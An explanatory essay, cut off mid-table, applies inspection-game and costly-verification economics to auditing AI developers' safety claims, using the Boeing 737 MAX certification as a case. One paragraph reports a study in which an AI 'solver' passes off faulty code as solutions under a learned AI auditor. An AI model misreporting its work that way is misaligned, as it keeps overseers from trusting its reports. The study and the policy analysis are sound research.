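# How often to audit self-reported safety claims: game theory and its fit to frontier AI developers

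## The problem and the basic model

Many safety rules depend on what a firm reports about its own product. The firm knows its test results, but the regulator sees only the report and has to pay for an inspection to learn whether it is true. Economists and game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s, under names such as inspection games, tax compliance and costly state verification. Their central question is how often a regulator must check reports to make lying unprofitable. Aviation, banking and environmental regulators all face this problem, as does anyone who wants to rely on what AI developers publish about the safety of their models.

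### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification in the United States relies largely on the manufacturer's own approvals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work, and under a programme dating from 2005, Boeing employees known as authorized representatives check Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf. They were supposed to handle well-understood, low-risk items while FAA staff kept the novel and safety-critical ones. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, takes these figures from the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA also had a duty to review its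 delegates' work according to risk, so it may have looked at more than the twelve tasks it kept.

The aircraft carried new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command, based on a single sensor's reading. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because, according to the minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. In a 2012 simulator test, Boeing's own test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation, a condition the pilot found "catastrophic"; federal guidelines assume a response within four. Four authorized representatives knew of this result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours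 the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing coordinated the two steps. Crashes of the aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

Not all of this was lying. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would cope when it misfired, a terrible assumption but possibly a sincere one. The committee also conceded that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator data. In the theory of auditing, a *false claim* is a statement of safety that the developer knows to be untrue. Honest errors don't count, because a penalty cannot deter developers from making a false statement they believe is true. The criminal case against Boeing rested on the narrower ground of knowing deception. In a statement reported by Inside Defense, the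 company said the case stemmed from two former employees' "intentional failure to inform" the FAA group that decides on pilot training.

The punishment was slow and hard to foresee. Boeing settled the fraud charge in 2021 for over $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty, and the largest part, $1.77 billion, was a commitment to Boeing's airline customers, according to Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors concluded in 2024 that Boeing had violated the settlement, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, and a judge rejected the plea deal. The same article reports that the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 under a new deal, worth another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and that an appeals court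 let the dismissal stand in March 2026. The appeals court declined to rehear the matter in May, according to Curley (2026), *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. The commercial damage was far larger than any fine. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), which introduces its model of inspections with this case, puts Boeing's operational loss at over $20 billion.

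### What AI developers report

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models and publish some of the results in system cards. These documents describe a model's behaviour and the risks its developer looked for, which include criminals using the model for cyberattacks, errors that harm users, and theft of the model itself. System cards often cite outside findings too, and government testers in the UK and the US have found problems before release that developers then fixed. For the most part, though, the developer chooses what to test and publish.

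A reader of a system card cannot tell exactly how the developer ran a test, whether the result holds in ordinary use, or whether someone softened or left out a bad finding. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that more openness would not solve this problem, because some details, such as how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, should stay confidential. Testing the public product is not enough either, since a developer may use its riskiest systems only internally or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. Developers that admit outside assessors do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and so have a stake in the remedy, but the paper still seems right that the information needed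 to confirm or refute a safety claim is held inside the company.

### Players, messages and beliefs

The simplest model has two players, a developer and a regulator. Only the developer knows whether its product meets the safety standard. It sends the regulator a message that either claims the product is safe or admits that it fails the standard. The regulator then decides whether to audit. Each player receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player.

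A player's best response is the strategy that gives the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. If both players are choosing best responses, neither would gain by changing strategy alone, and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Some games, usually including auditing, have no such equilibrium when each player must choose one action with certainty. If the regulator never audits, developers with unsafe products lie. If they all lie, auditing is worthwhile. If the regulator audits everyone, lying stops, but if no developer lies, the regulator would rather save its money. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, for instance by auditing each claim with a probability of 30%.

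Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have unsafe products and that half of those 20 lie. The regulator then receives 80 true safety claims and 10 false ones, so a claim lowers the chance that the product is unsafe from 20% to 10/90, or about 11%. If all 20 lie, the regulator receives 100 claims and learns nothing from them, because the chance stays at 20%.

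Without audits, a safety claim is *cheap talk*, a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a sender of cheap talk will still reveal part of what it knows if its interests are close enough to the receiver's. Here they are not close enough, because a developer with an unsafe product wants the regulator to believe the product is safe, just as a developer with a safe one does. If the regulator believed every claim, every unsafe developer would claim to be safe, and the regulator would no longer have reason to believe them. Economists call this outcome, in which safe and unsafe developers send the same message, a pooling equilibrium. Brundage and colleagues worry about its commercial form, in which careful developers pay for safety work and careless ones make similar claims while spending less.

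A company can suffer for publishing a false safety claim if an accident exposes it, as Boeing did. But it suffers because the claim was exposed, and waiting for an accident is a bad way to expose false claims.

An audit backed by a penalty can expose a false claim earlier. A developer whose claim is true loses nothing from an inspection, assuming that the inspector never condemns a safe product and ignoring the staff time an audit takes. A developer whose claim is false risks losing what it gained from the claim and paying a penalty. Making the claim is therefore riskier when it is false, and this difference allows the claim to carry information.

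### The running example

Most of the theory can be explained with one set of illustrative numbers. The unit of money is arbitrary because only the ratios between the values affect the results.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share unsafe: the fraction of developers whose product fails the standard, as the regulator believes before any report | | 0.2 |
| Gain: what an unsafe developer earns from a false claim that the regulator believes | G | 10 |
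| Penalty: what a caught developer loses on top of any gain it forfeits | F | 40 |
| Audit cost: what one audit costs the regulator | c | 2 |
| Harm averted: what the regulator's side saves when an audit exposes an unsafe product | L | 20 |
| Detection rate: the chance that an audit of a false claim exposes it | d | 1 |
| Payoff from an honest admission | | 0 |

The audit takes place before release, so a caught developer forfeits the gain. Write *p* for the audit probability, the chance that the regulator audits a given safety claim. A developer with an unsafe product can admit the fact and get 0. If it lies, it escapes the audit with probability 1 − p and earns G; with probability p the audit exposes it and it loses F. Lying therefore pays if

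(1 − p)G − pF > 0.

Collecting the terms in p turns this into G > p(G + F), so lying stops paying once p reaches the *deterrence threshold*

p = G/(G + F) = 10/50 = 0.2.

At an audit probability of 0.1, a developer expects 9 − 4 = 5 from lying and will lie, while at 0.3 it expects 7 − 12 = −5 and will not. At 0.2 the expected payoff from lying is zero and the developer is indifferent, so a cautious regulator would audit slightly more often. This assumes that the developer knows p and F and cares only about the average outcome.

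An audit after release changes the sum, because by then the developer has already earned its money. If it keeps the gain and pays only the penalty, lying pays whenever G − pF > 0, and the threshold rises to

p = G/F = 10/40 = 0.25.

Auditing one claim in five no longer suffices, since a liar would expect to gain 10 − 8 = 2. In many real cases, a developer that is caught keeps only part of the gain. If it keeps half, the threshold is 10/45, or about 0.22. Boeing's was one such case, since it delivered its first MAX in May 2017 and the FAA did not ground the aircraft until March 2019.

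The gap between 0.2 and 0.25 is small because the penalty in the example is four times the gain. If the penalty falls to 5, the gain-forfeited threshold rises to 10/15, or 0.67, an audit rate that is expensive but possible. The gain-retained threshold rises to 2, which no probability can reach. Even a developer that is certain of an audit comes out 5 ahead by lying. The FAA may have been in this position well before the crashes. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing resolved 13 enforcement investigations by paying $12 million and agreeing to pay up to $24 million more if it did not meet the terms. The House committee compared those sums with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion from 2010 to 2015, but the relevant comparison is with G, the gain from the violations. If the violations saved Boeing more than $36 million, and it kept the savings, fines on that scale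 could not have deterred them at any rate of inspection.

The share of developers that are unsafe, the audit cost and the harm averted determine whether an audit is worthwhile for the regulator, but they do not affect either threshold. If every unsafe developer lied, an audit costing 2 would have a 0.2 chance of averting a harm of 20, for an expected saving of 4. If none lied, the audit would save nothing. A regulator that decides case by case therefore has no reason to keep auditing once everyone is honest, so the amount of lying depends on whether the regulator can commit to audits in advance.

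### Where the models come from

The oldest of these models came out of arms control. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, asked how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods when the other side can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general solution. In the smallest case, there are two periods and one inspection, and a violator gains 1 if the inspector misses the violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If the inspector always visits in the same period, the violator can safely violate in the other. The best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3, which makes both timings equally good for the violator. Someone who violates at once escapes two times in three, for an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Someone who waits finds that the inspection has already been used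 one time in three, violates then, and otherwise complies, which also averages 1/3. A caught violator in this game loses the reward and pays a penalty, as in the gain-forfeited version of the running example.

Gary Becker's essay on crime and punishment (1968) treated the offender as someone who weighs a gain against the probability and size of a punishment. In this model, a larger punishment can make up for a lower probability. Doubling the penalty in the running example to 80 lowers the deterrence threshold from 0.2 to 0.11, so the regulator gets the same deterrence from little more than half the audits. Because each audit costs 2 and raising a fine costs almost nothing, the cheapest policy is to audit rarely and set enormous penalties, up to the limit of what a developer can pay and believes it will have to pay.

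In the 1970s, economists applied Becker's model of the offender to tax evasion. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo (1972) modelled a taxpayer who decides how much income to hide, given a fixed chance of an audit. Robert Townsend (1979) took the position of the party paying for the audits and asked which reports are worth the cost of checking, a problem known as costly state verification. Achim and Knoepfle list Gale and Hellwig (1985), Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) alongside Townsend among the early papers on this problem. They count among the literature's main findings the cutoff rule, under which the auditor verifies reports on one side of a threshold and accepts the rest unchecked. A tax authority checks low reported incomes, because taxpayers cheat by understating what they earned. A safety regulator should instead check the favourable reports, because a developer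 with a safe product gains nothing by calling it unsafe. The regulator can therefore accept every admission that a product is unsafe and spend its whole audit budget on safety claims.

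## When the auditor decides case by case

When a regulator receives a safety claim, it can decide whether an audit is likely to be worth the cost. If it always decides this way, developers can work out which claims it will find suspicious enough to check. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) studied this problem for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *The Tax Compliance Game*. Allingham and Sandmo had treated the chance of an audit as fixed. Graetz and colleagues made the IRS a second player, which reads the tax return, estimates what an audit would bring in and then decides whether to pay for one. They ruled out audit policies that the IRS announces in advance, because it would do better by departing from its policy once the returns had arrived, and taxpayers who foresaw this would ignore the announcement.

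The moves come in the same order in the running example. The regulator sees a safety claim, then decides whether to spend 2 on an audit that would save 20 if the claim is false.

### Why full honesty does not last

With the running example's numbers, neither universal honesty nor universal lying can last. If every unsafe developer tells the truth, audits find no false claims, so the regulator stops paying for them and developers can lie without being caught. If every unsafe developer lies, the regulator audits every claim, and each liar would have done better to admit the problem.

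In the remaining outcome, some unsafe developers lie and the regulator audits some of the claims. Economists call this a semi-separating equilibrium because the messages only partly separate safe developers from unsafe ones. The regulator can be certain a product is unsafe if its developer admits it, but a safety claim only makes it more likely that the product is safe.

### Solving for the two rates

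A player will randomise only if both of its options have the same expected payoff. The lying rate must therefore make the regulator indifferent between auditing and not auditing, and the audit probability must make an unsafe developer indifferent between lying and admitting that it is unsafe.

Take the regulator first. If a fraction μ of safety claims is false, an audit saves μL on average and costs c. The two are equal when

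μ = c/L = 2/20 = 0.1.

The regulator is indifferent when one claim in ten is false. To find the lying rate that produces this fraction, write u for the share unsafe and s for the lying rate. False claims come from a fraction us of all developers and true claims from a fraction 1 − u, so by Bayes' rule

μ = us/(us + 1 − u).

With u = 0.2 and μ = 0.1 this becomes 0.2s = 0.1(0.2s + 0.8), or 0.18s = 0.08, which gives s = 0.44. The general formula is

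s = (1 − u)c / (u(L − c)).

An unsafe developer is indifferent between lying and admitting when (1 − p)G = pF, which gives the deterrence threshold of p = 0.2 from the basic model. At that audit probability, both choices earn it 0 on average, so it is willing to lie 44% of the time. If gains differ slightly between developers, the regulator will see the same overall rate without any developer choosing at random, because those with the most to gain will lie and the others will admit.

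In a population of 100 developers, 80 make true claims, about 8.9 make false ones and 11.1 admit that their products are unsafe. The regulator audits a fifth of the 88.9 claims, or about 17.8. It spends 35.6 on these audits and saves the same amount by exposing 1.8 false claims. About 7.1 unsafe products still get through.

Those 7.1 products cause harm of 142 and the audits cost 36, so the regulator's side loses 178 in total, or 1.78 per developer. With no audits, every unsafe developer would lie and the loss would be 4 per developer. The whole improvement comes from the 11.1 developers that admit the truth because they might be audited. Counting only the false claims that audits expose would miss this benefit and make the audits seem barely to break even.

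### When the regulator audits nobody

The semi-separating equilibrium exists only if audits would be worth their cost when every unsafe developer lies. If the share of unsafe developers is 0.08 and they all lie, 8 claims in 100 are false. An audit then saves 1.6 on average and costs 2, so the regulator audits no one, and every unsafe developer earns 10 by lying. This pooling equilibrium occurs whenever the share of unsafe developers is below c/L, which is 0.1 here. Graetz and colleagues found the same outcome in the tax game when audits are expensive, when few taxpayers are willing to cheat, or when few have a high income to hide.

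The regulator's loss is greatest at the edge of this region. It loses 1.6 per developer when the share unsafe is 0.08, and 2 when the share is 0.1. Beyond that point the loss falls, to 1.78 at a share of 0.2 and 1.11 at 0.5. Once audits are worthwhile, more unsafe developers make every safety claim more suspicious, so fewer of them can lie before the regulator wants to audit everyone. Those that admit they are unsafe cause the regulator no loss here, because their products stay off the market. A regulator that believes its industry is mostly safe may therefore leave all false claims unchecked.

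The pooling region shrinks when harms are rare but very severe. If a product that an audit exposed as unsafe would have done harm of 2,000 instead of 20, audits would be worthwhile even if only one developer in a thousand were unsafe. This assumes the regulator counts all of the harm as its own loss. A regulator that worried mainly about its budget would act as if L were much smaller.

Honest developers can also push an industry into the pooling region. Reinganum and Wilde, in *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor*, proposed a model in which a fixed fraction of taxpayers always tells the truth. Graetz and colleagues also included such people and found that, over a wide range, their number has no effect on total evasion. If half of the twenty unsafe developers in the running example would never lie, the other ten lie at a rate of 0.89, and the regulator still receives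 8.9 false claims. If only eight of the twenty would ever lie, fewer than one claim in ten is false even if all eight lie. The regulator then stops auditing, all eight lie, and the number of false claims falls from 8.9 to 8. Graetz and colleagues warned against basing policy on their result, which depends on the regulator knowing the fraction of honest firms and adjusting to it perfectly.

### What changes each rate

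The table below changes one number at a time in the running example.

| Change | Audit probability | Lying rate | Regulator's loss per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| Penalty of 80 instead of 40 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| Gain of 20 instead of 10 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| Audit cost of 1 instead of 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Harm averted of 40 instead of 20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.68 |
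| Share unsafe of 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Share unsafe of 0.08 instead of 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.60 |

As long as some auditing takes place, the developer's gain and penalty affect only the audit probability, while the audit cost, the harm averted and the share unsafe affect only the lying rate. This counterintuitive result follows from how each rate is found. The lying rate has to keep the regulator indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so it depends on the regulator's gains and costs.

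Cheaper audits reduce lying because the regulator is willing to audit claims that look less suspicious. They also slightly reduce the number of audits, from 17.8 to 16.8 per 100 developers, because developers make fewer false claims. If the audit cost rises to 4, every unsafe developer lies, and at any higher cost the regulator stops auditing. Graetz and colleagues describe the same pattern for the IRS, where more expensive audits lead to more evasion and, as long as audits are still worth their cost, to more audits.

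They also found that a higher tax on high incomes reduces evasion. The higher tax makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes each audit more profitable for the IRS, and that profit determines how much people cheat. In the running example, if the gain and the harm averted both double, the audit probability rises to 0.33 and the lying rate falls to 0.21.

### The dispute over penalties

Doubling the penalty in this game has no effect on lying, a result that the political scientist George Tsebelis made famous. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) argued that economists of crime had committed the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" of treating a rational opponent as part of nature. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, but a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting the police that way,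 because the police want to patrol when drivers speed and would rather stay away when they don't.

Tsebelis' game has the same structure as the audit game, except that the police receive no report before they act. Its only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where how often drivers speed depends on the police's payoffs and how often the police patrol depends on the drivers' payoffs. Tsebelis wrote that a higher fine may reduce speeding for a while, but the police will notice and patrol less until speeding returns to its old level. Rewards for obeying the law fail for the same reason. He also applied the argument to regulated industries, where he expected changes in fines to have no effect on firms' equilibrium behavior. To reduce violations, an authority should change the monitoring agency's payoffs.

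When the regulator decides case by case, a higher penalty still saves on audits, which was the attraction of Becker's policy of rare checks and enormous fines, but extra harm cancels out the saving. With a penalty of 80, the regulator spends about 16 less on audits per 100 developers, and false claims that it would otherwise have exposed cause about 16 more in harm. The number of unsafe products that get through rises from 7.1 to 7.9.

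Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, contrasted the claim with the economic and sociological accounts of crime. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) obtained the same result from two richer games, one in which neither side fully knows the other's payoffs and one in which the players have more than two options. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, applied Tsebelis's game to tax evasion. Spengler (2014) added a corrupt official who may collude with a client, and found that higher penalties on the client can make corruption more likely.

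Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that the general criticism of decision theory had held up against the commentaries on it, but they questioned the claim that changing one player's payoffs does not change that player's behaviour. That claim rests on several assumptions that a real regulator may not meet.

The effect of a larger fine depends on who receives it. Tsebelis' police gain nothing from a larger fine. The IRS in Graetz and colleagues' model keeps the money, so a larger fine makes audits more profitable and reduces both evasion and auditing. Suppose the regulator in the running example counted the penalty of 40 as its own income. Exposing a false claim would then be worth 60 to it, and the lying rate would be 0.14. Doubling the penalty would lower the rate to 0.08. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives a general formula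 for the inspection game. The violation rate in that model also falls as the fine rises, again because the inspector collects the fine. A safety regulator whose fines go to the treasury is closer to Tsebelis' police.

The penalty must also be large enough for the game to have a mixed equilibrium. When a caught developer keeps its gain and the penalty is only 5, no audit rate deters lying, and raising the penalty to 40 would cut the lying rate from 1 to 0.44. Tsebelis accepted this when he discussed economic sanctions, where he expected a country to offend every time if the penalty was smaller than the benefit. The paradox applies only to penalties already large enough to deter, and the fines Boeing paid before the crashes may have been too small.

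A limited audit budget weakens the paradox further. Suppose the regulator can afford only 12 audits for its 100 developers. With a penalty of 40, unsafe developers are deterred from lying only if they expect an audit probability of at least 0.2 per claim. The regulator cannot audit that often, so they all lie. With a penalty of 80, the threshold is 0.11, which the regulator can reach, and the lying rate falls to 0.44. The regulator's loss drops from 3.76 to 1.78 per developer. The higher penalty therefore reduces lying, as Becker would have expected.

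Budget limits also give developers a reason to care whether others lie. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, call this congestion. Each additional low-income report makes the IRS less likely to audit any other. With a budget of ten audits and a penalty of 80, the running example has more than one equilibrium. If 44% of unsafe developers lie, ten audits are just enough to keep lying unprofitable. If all of them lie, the regulator can check only one claim in ten, and lying is profitable. Either outcome could occur, depending on what developers expect of each other.

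Real agencies do run short of money. The 1984 paper cites an estimate that the IRS's matching programme found 9.4 million cases of under-reported income in 1979, of which the agency investigated 3.6 million. On average, those investigations brought in about ten times what they cost. A regulator with an unlimited budget would keep auditing until the next audit only just covered its cost. Graetz and colleagues point out that the average return overstates the return on the next case, but it is hard to believe that the next case would only just have covered its cost.

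Tsebelis' account also doesn't say how long the agency takes to adjust. If inspectors need years to notice that violations have fallen, a higher penalty could deter violations until they do. He argued that the equilibrium would still emerge if both sides copied whatever had worked best in the last period, or if the police were fully rational and the public short-sighted. But a rational inspector that can commit to its schedule does much better than in that equilibrium. In the arms-control game, von Stengel shows that an inspector who commits to the same random schedule gets full compliance for as long as inspections remain.

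As evidence, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime. This is weak support because legislatures often raise penalties in response to rising crime, as Tsebelis noted, and that would hide any deterrent effect in the data.

### Experiments on inspection games

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter sets the penalty. Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker tested Tsebelis' prediction in two experiments published in 2009. Heavier punishment led inspectors to inspect less, as he predicted, but it also reduced crime, contrary to his prediction. They attributed the difference to limits on how far people think through an opponent's reaction. If they are right, penalties deter partly because real people are worse at this game than the theory assumes. Large companies with legal departments may be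 better at it than experimental subjects, so the deterrent effect could be weaker for them.

*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for people who broke a standard with bonuses for people who met it. Standard theory predicted that fines would reduce violations and that bonuses would increase them. Bonuses would have this effect if the authority itself paid them whenever an inspection found compliance, because inspections would become more expensive and the authority would need a higher chance of a violation to justify one. If the regulator in the running example paid 1 to each developer whose claim survived an audit, the lying rate would rise from 0.44 to 0.67. In the experiment, fines did deter violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

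The success of fines in that experiment doesn't refute Tsebelis. In a game of this kind, theory can predict deterrence only if the fine also changes what the authority gains from inspecting, and in his model the fine doesn't affect what the police gain. Rauhut and Junker's experiments test his predictions more directly. They support his prediction about inspections but contradict the one about crime.

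*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people in the game with AI models, a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check the answers. The game has the familiar equilibrium, in which the solver's rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards, and punishing the solver more harshly only reduces auditing. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that this equilibrium is not generally stable when both sides learn gradually from their rewards. This casts doubt on Tsebelis' claim that players who merely copy what works will reach it, and suggests that rates of lying and auditing could keep swinging. Agarwal and colleagues responded by adjusting the rewards throughout training. With a small language model that writes computer code, their method reduced hallucinations, in this case faulty code that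 the model offered as a solution, by as much as 52%. We can learn little from this about how companies would respond to a regulator, because the experiment only involved training software.

### Reports on a scale

A developer usually reports more than "safe" or "unsafe". It may publish a score or an estimate of risk, and the regulator can be more suspicious of some values than of others. Reinganum and Wilde, in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion*, pointed out that tax evasion differs from ordinary crimes such as burglary because the taxpayer files a report beforehand. An authority that audited every return with the same probability would ignore the information in those reports.

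Reinganum and Wilde first had the IRS commit to auditing everyone who reported less than a certain income. Caltech's magazine, *Engineering & Science* (1986), explained that the only people audited are then those with no incentive to lie, so the audits bring in nothing, yet the IRS has to carry them out to keep the threat credible. Reinganum and Wilde's 1986 paper, *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance*, drops the commitment and has the IRS decide whether to audit each report after reading it. In equilibrium, the chance of an audit falls gradually as reported income rises.

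The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose each product has a true risk between 10 and 100 points, and developers want to report less than the truth. An audit costs 2 and saves 0.2 for every point of risk the developer concealed, so the regulator is indifferent about auditing when it expects to find 2/0.2 = 10 hidden points. It would always audit if it expected more and never audit if it expected less. In equilibrium, therefore, every developer understates its risk by exactly 10 points.

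The audit probability has to make 10 points the best lie for everyone. Assume that a developer's gain and penalty both grow in proportion to the points it conceals, and that the penalty is four times the gain, as before. A developer with true risk r that reports x then expects a payoff proportional to

(r − x)(0.2 − p(x)),

where p(x) is the chance of an audit after a report of x. Shading the report down by another point increases the amount concealed but also makes an audit more likely. The two effects balance at 10 hidden points if

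p(x) = 0.2(1 − e^(−(90 − x)/10)).

The worst product has a true risk of 100 and a reported risk of 90, and the regulator never audits it. The regulator audits a report of 80 with probability 0.13, a report of 60 with probability 0.19, and reports near zero with probability just under 0.2. The probability of an audit rises as the reported risk falls, but never quite reaches the deterrence threshold.

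This is a separating equilibrium, since each level of risk leads to a different report. Every developer understates its score by 10 points, so the regulator can add them back to find the true one. It continues to audit because it needs proof before it can act, and because developers would hide more if it stopped. The result depends on the regulator knowing how much developers understate their scores, which is harder in a young industry with few past audits.

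### When reading the report is costly

All of these models assume that the regulator can read the report without spending any resources, but a safety document may run to hundreds of pages and take expert time to read properly. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (Bearman, 2023) studies games in which the receiver must spend resources just to see the message. This monitoring reveals what the sender said, whereas an audit checks whether it was true.

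In a pooling equilibrium, every sender sends the same message. Bearman proves that many pooling equilibria that depend on the receiver watching for deviations survive in a slightly altered form when monitoring has a small cost. An argument by Tommaso Denti would seem to rule these equilibria out. A receiver who expects the same message from every sender learns nothing by reading it, so even a tiny cost is enough to stop the receiver from reading. Bearman shows that every pooling equilibrium with a nonzero index, a number from topology, has another equilibrium close to it in the game with costly monitoring.

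In the standard example, Anne is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. Bob wants to fight her only if she is weak, and he can look at what she is having for breakfast. Strong Anne prefers beer and weak Anne prefers quiche, but if Bob always looks, weak Anne drinks beer to avoid a fight. If looking lowers Bob's payoff, he would rather not look when she always drinks beer. But if he never looked, weak Anne would go back to quiche, and looking would become worthwhile. With Bearman's payoffs, the solution is for Bob to look half of the time and for weak Anne to choose quiche 20% of the time if looking lowers his payoff by 0.02, or 50% of the time if it lowers it by 0.05. Once the reduction exceeds 0.1, Bob stops looking altogether. As in the audit game, the watcher's payoffs determine how the other side behaves. A regulator that finds safety reports tedious will therefore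 read them only if some developers are careless enough to include revealing information.

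## When the audit rate is fixed in advance

A regulator that decides case by case audits one safety claim in five and still lets through 7.1 unsafe products for every 100 developers. Suppose it instead announces, before anyone reports, that it will audit each safety claim with probability 0.21, and developers believe it. A developer that lies about an unsafe product now expects a payoff of 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 40 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by admitting the product is unsafe. All 20 developers with unsafe products therefore admit it, and no unsafe product reaches the market.

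The regulator's only loss is the cost of its audits. At a rate barely above the threshold of 0.2, it audits 16 of the 80 safety claims at a total cost of 32, or 0.32 per developer. The loss was 1.78 per developer when the regulator decided case by case and 4 when it never audited.

The regulator gets this improvement with almost the same audit probability as before. Because it can commit to an audit rule in advance, its audits no longer depend on some developers lying. However, it has to carry out 16 audits that it expects to find nothing.

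### Inspector leadership

The game theorist Michael Maschler worked out this advantage in 1966, in a model of arms control. He let the inspector lead by announcing a probability of inspection and sticking to it, while the other side observes the announcement and responds. Von Stengel's finding of full compliance extends Maschler's result to violators who can offend several times for different rewards. Only the inspector benefits from the commitment. An unsafe developer in the running example earns 0 on average with or without it.

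At exactly the threshold, a violator would be indifferent between obeying and offending. Maschler assumed that it would then do what suits the inspector. Von Stengel argues that this must hold in any equilibrium, because the inspector could always make the violator prefer to obey by raising the audit probability slightly.

Commitment also makes auditing worthwhile in much safer industries. The regulator that decided case by case audited nobody when fewer than 10% of developers were unsafe. A committed regulator spends 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on each honest claim, or 0.4(1 − u) per developer, where u is the share unsafe. Without audits it would lose 20u per developer. It therefore loses less by auditing when u is above about 0.02, and less by letting the few unsafe developers lie when u is below that. At a share of 0.08, the committed regulator loses about 0.37 per developer, compared with 1.60 for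 the uncommitted one.

Higher penalties also become useful when the regulator commits to an audit rate, although they have no effect on lying in Tsebelis' game. With a penalty of 80, the regulator can lower its announced rate to just above 0.11 and still deter all lying, which reduces its audit cost per developer from 0.32 to 0.18.

### Which reports to audit

The literature on costly state verification assumes commitment. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied two people who want to share a risk, such as an investor and the owner of a firm. Only the owner knows the firm's earnings, unless the two pay to have them verified. Before the earnings are known, the investor and owner agree on a contract that sets when to verify and how much the owner must pay the investor.

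If the payment varied between two outcomes that nobody verified, the owner would always report the one with the lower payment. The payment must therefore be the same for all unverified outcomes. Verification is needed only when the owner asks to pay less than this fixed amount, and in the best contract that happens only when earnings are low. Townsend pointed out that a bond works this way, since the borrower pays a fixed sum unless it declares bankruptcy, and its books are examined only if it does. An insurance policy with a deductible works the same way. The insurer investigates only people who file claims, because those who don't file receive no money.

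For a safety regulator, the report that brings a benefit is the safety claim, so Townsend's argument supports the rule of auditing only those.

Townsend first assumed that each report was either certain to be verified or certain not to be, then showed that random verification can do better. If verification is certain, a liar does strictly worse than an honest person. The parties can therefore lower the probability somewhat without making lying attractive, and save the cost of the skipped verifications. He imagined them deciding whether to verify by drawing from an urn whose contents both knew. In the running example, auditing all 80 claims would cost 160, and a liar would lose 40. The regulator can cut the rate from 1 to just over 0.2 and save almost 128 without tempting anyone to lie.

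The larger the penalty, the fewer claims the regulator has to audit. If a caught developer forfeited its gain and paid nothing more, the deterrence threshold would be G/G = 1, and the regulator would have to audit every claim. At the other extreme, Townsend noted that if there were no limit on the threatened punishment, the audit probability could be brought close to zero.

### Why bigger claims need more audits

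Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, ruled out unlimited punishments by assuming nobody can lose more than they own. Their model covers any party that wants to extract money from someone whose wealth it can't see. The main application is income tax, but they also discuss brigands demanding tribute from a village, an example borrowed from a Kurosawa film. They looked for schemes that raise a given amount of revenue with as little auditing as possible.

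They illustrate these schemes with a small example. Half of the population has a wealth of 1, a quarter has 2 and a quarter has 3, and each audit costs 1. The collector can keep everything a liar owns but can't pay people more than they paid in. The best scheme for the collector is as follows.

| Reported wealth | Payment | Audit probability | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
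| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | |

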